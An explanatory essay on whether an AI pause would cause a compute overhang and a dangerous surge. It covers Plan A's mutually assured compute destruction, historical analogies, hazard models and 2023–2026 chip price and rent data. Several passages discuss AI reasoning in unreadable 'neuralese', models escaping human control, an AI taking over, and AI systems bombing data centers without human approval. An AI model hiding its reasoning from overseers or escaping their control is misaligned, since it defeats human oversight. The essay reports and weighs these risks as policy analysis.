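Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer designs. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people or other AIs can check it for signs of trouble. Developers might get more ability from the same hardware by letting models reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". With enough compute, they can instead use a larger model that reasons in words.

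Alexander also explains why the authors don't want to stop AI entirely and wait. They think the biggest risk of going slowly is that the deal collapses, since arms control treaties have often broken down. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving until a university-sized computer could train a dangerous AI, and then no country could trust the others to comply. This concern is a version of the overhang argument. The authors respond by proposing to get the benefits of the deal within a decade or two, before hardware and methods have improved that much.

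The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### If the deal fails

The growing stock of chips becomes a danger if one side abandons the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares accumulating them to building large wooden structures just outside a burning area to study the fire. Forethought, a research organization that works on the transition to advanced AI, supports much of the plan. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* attributes the criticism to Tom Davidson, whose estimates of compute needs and copies of GPT-4 also come up in the debate about overhangs.

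The criticism uses the plan's own numbers, in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 through 2033, then by something like 60% a year until 2040. Compute is then roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033, and grows roughly 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so an explosion in 2033 would run about 25 times (5²) faster than one in 2030. An explosion in 2040, after four factors of ten, would run about 600 times (5⁴) faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

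These figures are sensitive to the inputs. Forethought used the middle of the plan's range of growth rates for the years after 2033. The ends of the range would give a speedup in 2040 of about 240 or 1,600. A fivefold speedup for every tenfold increase in compute implies a research elasticity, the exponent relating the speed of research to its compute, of about 0.7. If the elasticity were 0.5, the speedups would be 10 and 100.

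A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more compute can't shorten every step, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. To fit a year of progress into a day, AIs would have to get around nearly all such delays immediately, with no time to test their workarounds. Another reader pointed out that current AIs need retraining to learn difficult new skills, and that retraining is far slower than generating ideas.

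If 10% of a year-long takeoff consists of waiting that no amount of compute can shorten, the takeoff lasts at least 36 days, even if everything else happens instantly. If only 1% consists of such waiting, a 600-fold speedup of the rest brings the total to a little over four days. The single day is therefore best read as an extreme case. But even five weeks would leave governments very little time to react, compared with the months or years forecast in the plan for a takeoff without a deal.

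The stock of methods would grow too. Companies publish their research and regulators then forbid part of it, so a country that left the deal would have powerful methods ready to use and the hardware to run them. More companies and countries would also have enough compute for a fast takeoff of their own. Forethought thinks this would make the pause unstable. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week and overpower everyone else, each country that feared such a project would be tempted to start one first.

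How much all this counts against the plan depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled takeoff is coming anyway, and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, would see little harm in a failed deal making it 100 times faster. Forethought contrasts this with the view that a shortage of compute would have prevented any intelligence explosion, and that the risk of extinction was only 10%. On that view, a failed deal could cause a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened. The plan accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that building more compute could easily leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down, unless countries prepare in advance to get rid of the compute.

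### The threat to destroy data centers

The plan would eliminate the overhang through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would work only as long as China kept sending them encrypted permission messages, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

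The data centers would be located near the rival so that their owners couldn't hope to defend them. A country leaving the deal is expected to wreck its own data centers before the rival can seize them, so destroying them might not require an attack. Both countries would then fall back on smaller protected reserves of chips, in proportions that match the balance before the deal. If this works, the extra compute is destroyed when a country leaves the deal, and no surge follows.

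Forethought doubts that countries could detect a violation and respond within days, which a very fast takeoff would require. It doubts even more that they would choose to respond. Russia and the United States refrain from nuclear attack because each expects the other to retaliate. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centers, since it would expect to lose its own, but the plan works only if China is willing to destroy them anyway.

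China would also have its own reason not to carry out the threat if the United States broke the deal. In the plan's version of 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the protected reserves follow the older shares of 80% and 8%. Carrying out the threat would take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States might also keep much of what it had learned by breaking the deal. Joining the race could therefore look better to China than punishing the United States, unless China's leaders firmly believed that a fast takeoff would be a disaster for everyone. Forethought notes that leaders change and that public support for a pause could fade over ten years.

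The destruction would have to extend far beyond data centers. If the chip factories survived, the offending country could rebuild, and if its robots survived, they could build new factories. The plan therefore also keeps factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

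A country might also carry out the threat for the wrong reasons. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that each government would gain a simple way to cripple the other's economy, though it would lose its own data centers too. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might decide during some unrelated conflict that it would benefit from destroying both countries' compute. Signing would expose each country to this definite danger, which is easier to see than the vague and uncertain danger it already faces from AI.

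Forethought suggests that, as the overhang grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone had time to correct it, and the deal's safety would depend on trusting AI systems with weapons.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. Krier had predicted that the plan would push countries into a more dangerous race. The response argues that a race after the deal would be easier to manage than the one expected by default, because countries would already have the means to slow down and to coordinate on safer kinds of AI. This is persuasive for disputes that both governments want to settle, but less reassuring when one government has decided to win, which is the case Forethought has in mind.

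### Freezing hardware instead

An alternative is to reverse the plan, with governments banning new AI compute and new chip factories but letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, developers would restart with about as much compute as they had when it began. Forethought leans toward this approach, though it isn't sure which plan is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

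It agrees with the plan's authors that progress through compute is probably safer while the deal holds, and calls the ability to read a model's reasoning "a big deal". It accepts that better methods would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. To limit the leaks, it proposes tighter security and a preference for methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. The second idea is plausible because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain came from methods that help more at larger scale. Companies could also design their software and chips for each other, so that a stolen program would run very badly on other hardware.

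Forethought favors starting with a hardware freeze mainly because a freeze is easier to undo. If governments find that they can't make models with unreadable reasoning safe, they can lift the freeze and build more chips, though this takes time. If they start by building chips and then find that they can't enforce the deal, they have to destroy data centers and factories worth enormous sums. Owners will resist that more strongly as the value of their property grows.

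A reader of Forethought thought that relying on software controls would be considerably worse, because progress in methods is hard to predict and someone might invent a kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Regulators can count chips, but they would have to agree on which research was acceptable. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the same point by imagining an Indian company that publishes a vague paper and has a model that seems slightly smarter. Rivals copy the technique within weeks, and it has spread everywhere by the time presidents discuss it. This reader doubted that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two, but trusted them to control factories. The objection also applies to Plan A, which depends on regulators holding back dangerous methods.

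How fast software would improve on a frozen stock of chips is uncertain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better methods, and the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. Under this model, a hardware freeze would slow software progress even without rules about research, although developers could still make some progress by moving existing chips from other work to AI research.

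The model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, so it can't show what would happen once AIs do the research themselves. If they could keep finding better methods on the same chips, a freeze would keep an intelligence explosion from being 25 or 600 times faster but would not prevent it.

Some people want to go further than a freeze. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily while letting progress in methods continue, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The group lists that variant among about five competitors to its own plan. Another participant proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, which would leave less compute at the end of the pause than at the beginning. If the deal then collapsed,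 countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading models again, and could use that time to negotiate a new deal.

One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main doubt was that if the world had dismantled its data centers, a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would otherwise be insignificant, could be the most powerful. It might improve its methods for ten years while the other countries argued about how to restart, and then be close to automating AI research when nobody else was. The participant who had made the proposal thought espionage would probably expose such a project. He added that even if it built a very capable AI, that AI would have few robots and little other compute to take over.

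The protection from dismantling depends on how long rebuilding would take. The hardest machines to replace, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. A reader noted that China had been trying to build its own since about 2019, had a prototype by 2025, and was aiming for working chips in 2028. That is roughly nine years for a country with strong state support and former ASML engineers. A country that had built such machines before, and still had people who remembered how, could probably do it faster.

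## The case that the surge would be small or preventable

Skeptics of the overhang argument mostly accept that chips would get cheaper during a pause, but they doubt that developers would catch up quickly afterwards. Other things developers need might have fallen behind in the meantime, or governments might control how fast developers can start using the new hardware.

### Technologies that stopped and started again

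If pauses lead to surges, there should be examples from other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for a technology that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while some important input kept getting better. Once the obstacle was gone, the technology should have improved unusually fast until it returned to its old trend.

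He examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One was a database with 135 entries, most of which tracked a technology's cost and production over time. The other was a set of 21 case studies that mostly tracked record performance. When a graph had the right shape, he looked for the cause of the pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

Heninger found one partial match. The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Nobody broke the record again until 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the prewar trend before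 progress stopped again. Even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger thinks that if land speed had mattered more, someone might have tried a jet engine earlier and the improvement would have been more gradual.

The graph that looked most like an overhang showed the performance of optical cables, which leveled off and then jumped back to the old trend. But the delay came from within the field. Most new generations of cable had required one major design change, while the fourth required three that worked only in combination, so it took longer and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and replaced it with another. These cases resemble Sandberg's picture, in which progress stalls until researchers find the missing ideas. They don't show what happens when a government halts a technology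 that could have kept improving.

Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is a closer analogy to an AI pause. Industrial methods improved during those years, and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger also compared the overhang argument with expectations for nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made them far more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten. A full return to the old trend would cut them by a factor of a million, which none of the supporters predict. The comparison is a little unfair, because a reactor can't cost less than its steel and concrete, and Heninger himself doubts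 that the trend would have lasted. One reader still expected costs to catch up partly with the old trend, slowly at first while the industry rebuilt its workforce and faster later.

Another reader offered warships as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited construction of large warships, but aircraft kept improving. The treaty lapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, US aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The US Navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

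Heninger looked into this with a writer on naval history. The tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and some of the figures appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Without the war, it wouldn't have had them in 1945 even if there had been no treaty. This is a good reason not to treat the navy's growth as a technology catching up with its trend. The example is less reassuring about AI, because a pause based on a treaty could also end in a conflict that makes each side spend all it can.

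Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because bans seldom end completely. The people with the power to pass a ban are usually still there when it is about to expire, while the industry has lost money and influence. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and talented people. Investors may return quickly, but people who have changed careers are harder to recruit again. Heninger concludes that an overhang in AI is plausible, but that progress would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly.

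He doesn't report how many of the pauses in his graphs had outside causes. If only a handful did, one partial match among them is weak evidence of how often such pauses lead to surges.

A reader on the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI may be unusual because it depends mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause, whereas most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself. The time-horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues gives this some support. But part of compute's effect in that model comes from experiments, and a lab that couldn't run them during a pause would still have to run them afterwards.

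The training overhang of around 2012 is a precedent from within AI, and developers used it up only gradually. But they had to persuade investors at each step, whereas a lab coming out of a pause would already know that larger training runs are worth the expense.

### Who would keep buying chips

Heninger expects that a pause in AI would also slow the improvement of chips, because AI developers are among the biggest customers for the chips they use. By contrast, the builders of record-breaking cars bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so engines improved whether or not anyone was building these cars.

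*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 online post, extends this point to everything else AI development needs. It predicts that a pause would reduce chip production, research on better methods, investment in tools for large training runs, and the number of people entering the field. Much of this work has to happen in a fixed order, so developers couldn't make up all the lost time by spending more later.

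The author also argues that an overhang would do harm only if labs used it up quickly. Suppose that without a pause, AI would take two years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and that safety researchers would learn most of what they need in those two years. A pause reduces their learning time only if labs later make the same progress in much less than two years. If labs still need two years, the researchers gain the length of the pause. The author doubts that labs could use up a large overhang within months.

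One reader replied that after a three-year pause, the largest training run could be effectively 32,000 times bigger. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give a factor of 64. The reader assumed another factor of 64 from better methods and a factor of 8 from budgets that double every year.

That estimate is too high. If price-performance rises by 49% a year, as in the earlier example of a five-year pause, it improves 3.3-fold over three years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years. With the reader's eightfold increase in budgets, the combined gain is about 1,100-fold. Without a pause, if training compute quadrupled every year and methods improved at the same 3.5-fold rate, the gain over three years would be about 2,700-fold. A pause is therefore unlikely to leave labs further ahead than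 if they had never stopped.

A factor of 1,100 would still bring labs most of the way back to the old trend. But it assumes that research and budgets keep growing during the pause as they would have without it, which the post's author disputes. If methods improved at half their usual exponential rate and budgets stayed flat, the factor would be about 22. The size of the surge therefore depends much more on research and spending during the pause than on how fast chips get cheaper.

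Several readers thought demand for chips would hold up. Nvidia also sells graphics chips for video games, and companies would still need hardware to run existing models and put them into robots. One reader expected existing commitments to keep chip research going for a few years, and thought people would avoid the field only if a pause had already lasted five years or more and they expected it to continue.

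Judging roughly from Epoch AI's estimates, a narrow pause would directly remove little of the demand for compute. The five best-equipped developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If they all divide it as OpenAI did in 2025, research and development uses less than a quarter of the world total, and final training runs use about a tenth of that research and development share. A ban on the largest runs would then directly affect 2% or 3% of the compute in use. The indirect effect could be much larger, because many investors may be paying for data centers in the hope of better models.

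The post's author thought the chip shortage of 2023 showed that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, so they might be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted far fewer chips. A reader answered that there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build things. If those limits caused the shortage, a pause would give manufacturers time to catch up.

Another participant thought the answer depends on what kind of pause governments impose. If they stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much, and the post's argument would hold. If they stopped only the training of the largest models, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain, because most research would continue. Companies behind the leaders could also learn what the leaders already knew, so more of them would be ready to race when the pause ended. The participant considered this narrower pause the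 only realistic kind.

### Overhang as a reason to race

Some people have drawn a stronger conclusion from the overhang argument, that developers should advance AI as fast as possible. The smartest AIs would then always need a large share of the world's hardware, and nobody could suddenly run thousands of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject this idea on the book's website, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*

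Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become much more powerful once it passes certain thresholds. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that took up much of the world's hardware might be smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and could soon do thousands of times more thinking with the same resources. They believe there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

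Their other objection is that racing doesn't prevent a running overhang. If AI takes much more hardware to train than to run, the training cluster can run many copies as soon as training ends. By the earlier calculation, it could run a million, even if no other chips were idle. This objection is stronger than the one about thresholds, which relies on a loose comparison with evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that building smarter AIs as soon as possible would teach people how to control them. Developers grow these systems through training, and nobody knows how to make them reliably care about what their designers intend. Many opponents of a pause disagree because they think safety researchers learn the most from the most advanced models.

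OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and later pushed to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the argument was only an excuse. It could be right whatever Altman's motives were, but the episode points to a practical problem with it. Successful AI companies attract money for more chips, so racing tends to increase the supply of hardware it is meant to use up.

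None of this shows that a failed pause would be safe. If a better algorithm could run a thousand powerful AIs on today's hardware, every chip companies add during a pause would increase that number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, favors a halt that lasts until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's proposal. Because the halt would have no fixed end date, the main danger of a surge would come from the agreement breaking down.

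### Repeating the same path a year later

Even if chips pile up, a government might be able to stop developers from using them all at once. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this could happen at a single leading lab. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab uses half of it for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers.

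Suppose the lab starts with 100 units of compute and doubles its supply every six months. At full speed, it uses 50 units for capability research at the start and 100 of its 200 units six months later. If it instead spends the first year on safety research, it has 400 units when it starts developing stronger models. It can then take the same first steps at the same speed with 50 units, which is one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Six months later it needs 100 of its 800 units, again one eighth. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, and the other seven eighths of its compute are free for safety research or customers. In general, if compute grows by a factor of g during the delay, the lab needs its original share divided by g to keep the original pace.

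The surge returns if the lab goes back to using half its compute for capability research. Gan assumes a research elasticity of one half, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab would complete 18 months' worth of progress in just over 11 months and finish only 5.2 months late. It would work twice as fast as on the original path at first and about a third faster by the end. Forethought's figures for a failed Plan A were far higher, at 25 to 600 times the normal speed, mostly because compute grows at least 100-fold before that deal fails but only quadruples here.

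Whether faster progress is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Following Bostrom, Gan distinguishes between "state hazard" and "step hazard". State hazard builds up over time, because every month a model is in use gives it another chance to escape human control. Each advance adds step hazard, because the stronger model may have properties nobody foresaw.

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per month, provided it hasn't already happened. Adding up the hazard over all the months gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A lab that moves more slowly spends longer at each level of ability, which increases the total state hazard if safety research achieves nothing. It still takes the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change.

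In Gan's scenario, even a useless 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points from its full-speed level of 75%. The pause adds 0.028 to H while the lab waits, but the lab then passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels, which takes 0.201 off H. If the pause begins after about month 13, the probability rises, because the lab spends a year with a model that is already dangerous.

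The result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If a lab moves twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is the same. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares this case to Russian roulette. If each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are running, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk.

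If the danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly adds risk, which Gan identifies as the overhang worry. For example, suppose the step hazard per month quadruples when speed doubles. The lab then faces four times the monthly hazard for half the time, which doubles the total. Under the same rule, covering a stretch 1.6 times as fast raises its total step hazard by 60%, and covering it 25 times as fast raises it 25-fold. There is good reason to expect something like this in AI, because developers need time to find out what is wrong with one model before they train the next, though nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

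Safety research reduces the risk much more than the pause itself does. If the lab devotes a year entirely to safety, then uses one eighth of its compute to repeat the original path and the rest for safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would get nothing for 30 months. The lab could instead spend seven and a half months on safety first and then give customers about 39% of its compute, which leaves a risk of 8%.

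These numbers follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offered them as examples. He set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgment that strict risk limits could cut the danger to about 40%. He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%.

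Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate under any rule, which contradicts the demand argument. If chip purchases slowed during the pause, the lab would need more than one eighth of its compute to repeat the path, but it would also have less spare hardware for a surge.

The plan works only if someone enforces it after the pause. A government could limit how its own companies use their chips and have auditors check. But if an international agreement collapses, nobody is left to do this for every country. In Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years of full compliance with the pause.

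## How fast the cost of computing is falling

Computing has been getting cheaper since the first computers, but "cheaper" can refer to several prices, which don't always move together. The purchase price of an operation per second is the price of a chip divided by its speed. The rental price of a chip-hour is what a cloud company charges for an hour's use of a chip, and it rises with demand. The price of an AI capability is the cost of having a model do a given job, such as answering a set of exam questions. It falls when either models or chips improve. Installed compute is a quantity rather than a price, and it also depends on how much people spend.

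In early 2026, Nvidia's newest chips gave more than twice the performance per dollar of an H100, yet the rent on an H100 was rising. Installed compute matters most for an overhang, and the purchase price of chips affects how quickly developers could add to it.

### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of the chips sold, covering 24 chip models, by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The estimate therefore gives more weight to chips that sold in large numbers.

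Epoch AI defines a chip's performance as its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100's rated speed for 8-bit numbers comes to about 16 quadrillion "bit-operations" per second. At the chip's 2025 price of $26,000, that is 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. The average for all chips sold rose from about 560 billion in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

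Most of the increase came after mid-2024. Price-performance had grown only 6% a year until then, but it roughly doubled each year afterward as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Individual chips hardly got cheaper. The H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years, whereas the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, according to Epoch AI. With most spending already on Blackwell, average price-performance rose by less than 3% between the last two quarters of 2025. The next large gain will probably come with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which Nvidia had recently started shipping as of October 2026.

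Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a slower growth rate of about 40% a year, since the total rose 2.5-fold, from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion, in two and three-quarter years. Epoch AI gets 49% by fitting a line of constant percentage growth to all twelve quarters. Its rate is higher because the real figures were flat at first and steep later, so the best-fitting line starts about a fifth below the actual first quarter. Both calculations are correct, but three years of data with one big change of chip generation can't establish the long-run rate. The difference matters over longer periods. In the earlier example of a five-year pause, the sevenfold gain would be 5.4-fold at 40% a year, and anywhere from 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold across Epoch AI's interval.

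### What the measure leaves out

A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's measure leaves out this gain because it multiplies operations by the number of bits. But a lab that switches from 16 bits to 8 does get about twice as many operations from the chips it already has, if its models still train well. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for training. The long-run data in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) have a related problem, because they use speeds for 32-bit numbers, while modern training typically uses shorter ones.

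Rated speeds also don't include how quickly a chip can fetch numbers from memory or exchange them with other chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates of a running overhang based on rated speeds could therefore miss much of its growth.

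Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.9%, which means that production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, prices would halve and price-performance would double without any technical progress. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, partly because Google designs the chip and pays only its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would have to pay Google a margin too.

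Longer comparisons give similar rates. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate is 37% a year. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that also works out to 49% a year. Moore's law is equivalent to 41% a year. The economist William Nordhaus estimated a little over 30% a year for the twentieth century. Recent progress has been fast by these standards, but not fast enough to suggest that the trend in chip prices has fundamentally changed.

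### Rents in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys companies that rent out chips. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that H100 rents on one-year contracts fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. Most people in the industry expected the decline to continue as Blackwell chips arrived.

The typical rent for an H100 rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and freely available models. By March it was nearly impossible to rent H100s for any length of time, and some customers were renewing contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. At $2.35 an hour, 15 months of rent equals the chip's 2025 purchase price, although an owner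 also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity.

Rents kept rising until the autumn. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited data from the price tracker Ornn Data showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for its B200 and 35% for its H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

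The market weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". An executive cited in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese summary of that story, said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. SemiAnalysis found a smaller drop in contracts for the B300 and GB300, which fell 10% during November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips and is looking for more to rent, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little. He said that large, well-connected blocks were getting more expensive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

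An overhang of supply in this sense means servers that sellers can't find buyers for at the price they want. If Musk is right about where the overhang is, it would help companies that want to run more copies of existing models, but not a lab planning a very large training run, which needs many thousands of chips on a fast network.

Rents are also hard to measure, because companies negotiate most contracts privately. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A few weeks of falling prices are therefore weak evidence that the shortage is over.

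### How much compute people are buying

Epoch AI's quarterly figures can be used to separate the effect of better chips from that of bigger budgets. Buyers spent about $39 billion on the chips in its series in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Multiplying each year's spending by the compute a dollar bought gives the compute sold that year, and comparing the years gives its growth.

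| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on chips | 3.10-fold | 1.63-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Compute sold | 3.81-fold | 3.12-fold |

The amount of compute sold grew at broadly similar rates in 2024 and 2025, but most of the growth came from higher spending in 2024 and from better chips in 2025. Over the two years, spending grew fivefold and performance per dollar slightly more than doubled.

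More recent data show slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that newly added capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy H100s. Total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate. Installed compute would then increase about 98-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if it tripled every year.

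By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to install, so not all of these were running yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much computing power as in the quarter before. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

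### Memory, electricity and money

A company that suddenly had ten times its usual budget couldn't get ten times as many working chips within a few months. Memory was among the scarcest supplies in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. Manufacturers raised server prices by much more than the extra cost of the memory, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects, which left fewer chips for everyone else to rent. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors quickly, was also scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI processors, was short of capacity on its 3-nanometer production lines.

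Memory was still getting more expensive in the autumn. From October 1, the cloud company Nebius raised its price for one type of server memory by about 41% and its on-demand price for an H100 GPU from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The 49% figure reflects none of this, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and covers only the processor card or module. If the rest of the server gets more expensive, a complete system can offer little more performance per dollar than one from the year before, even when its processors are much better. Anyone extending the 49% trend through 2026 should allow for this.

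Electricity supply takes longer to expand than memory production. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. In PJM, the largest US electricity market, the price paid to power plants for being available rose from $28.92 to $333.44 per megawatt-day over four auctions, according to Wing. In September, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* named power infrastructure as a key constraint in China too.

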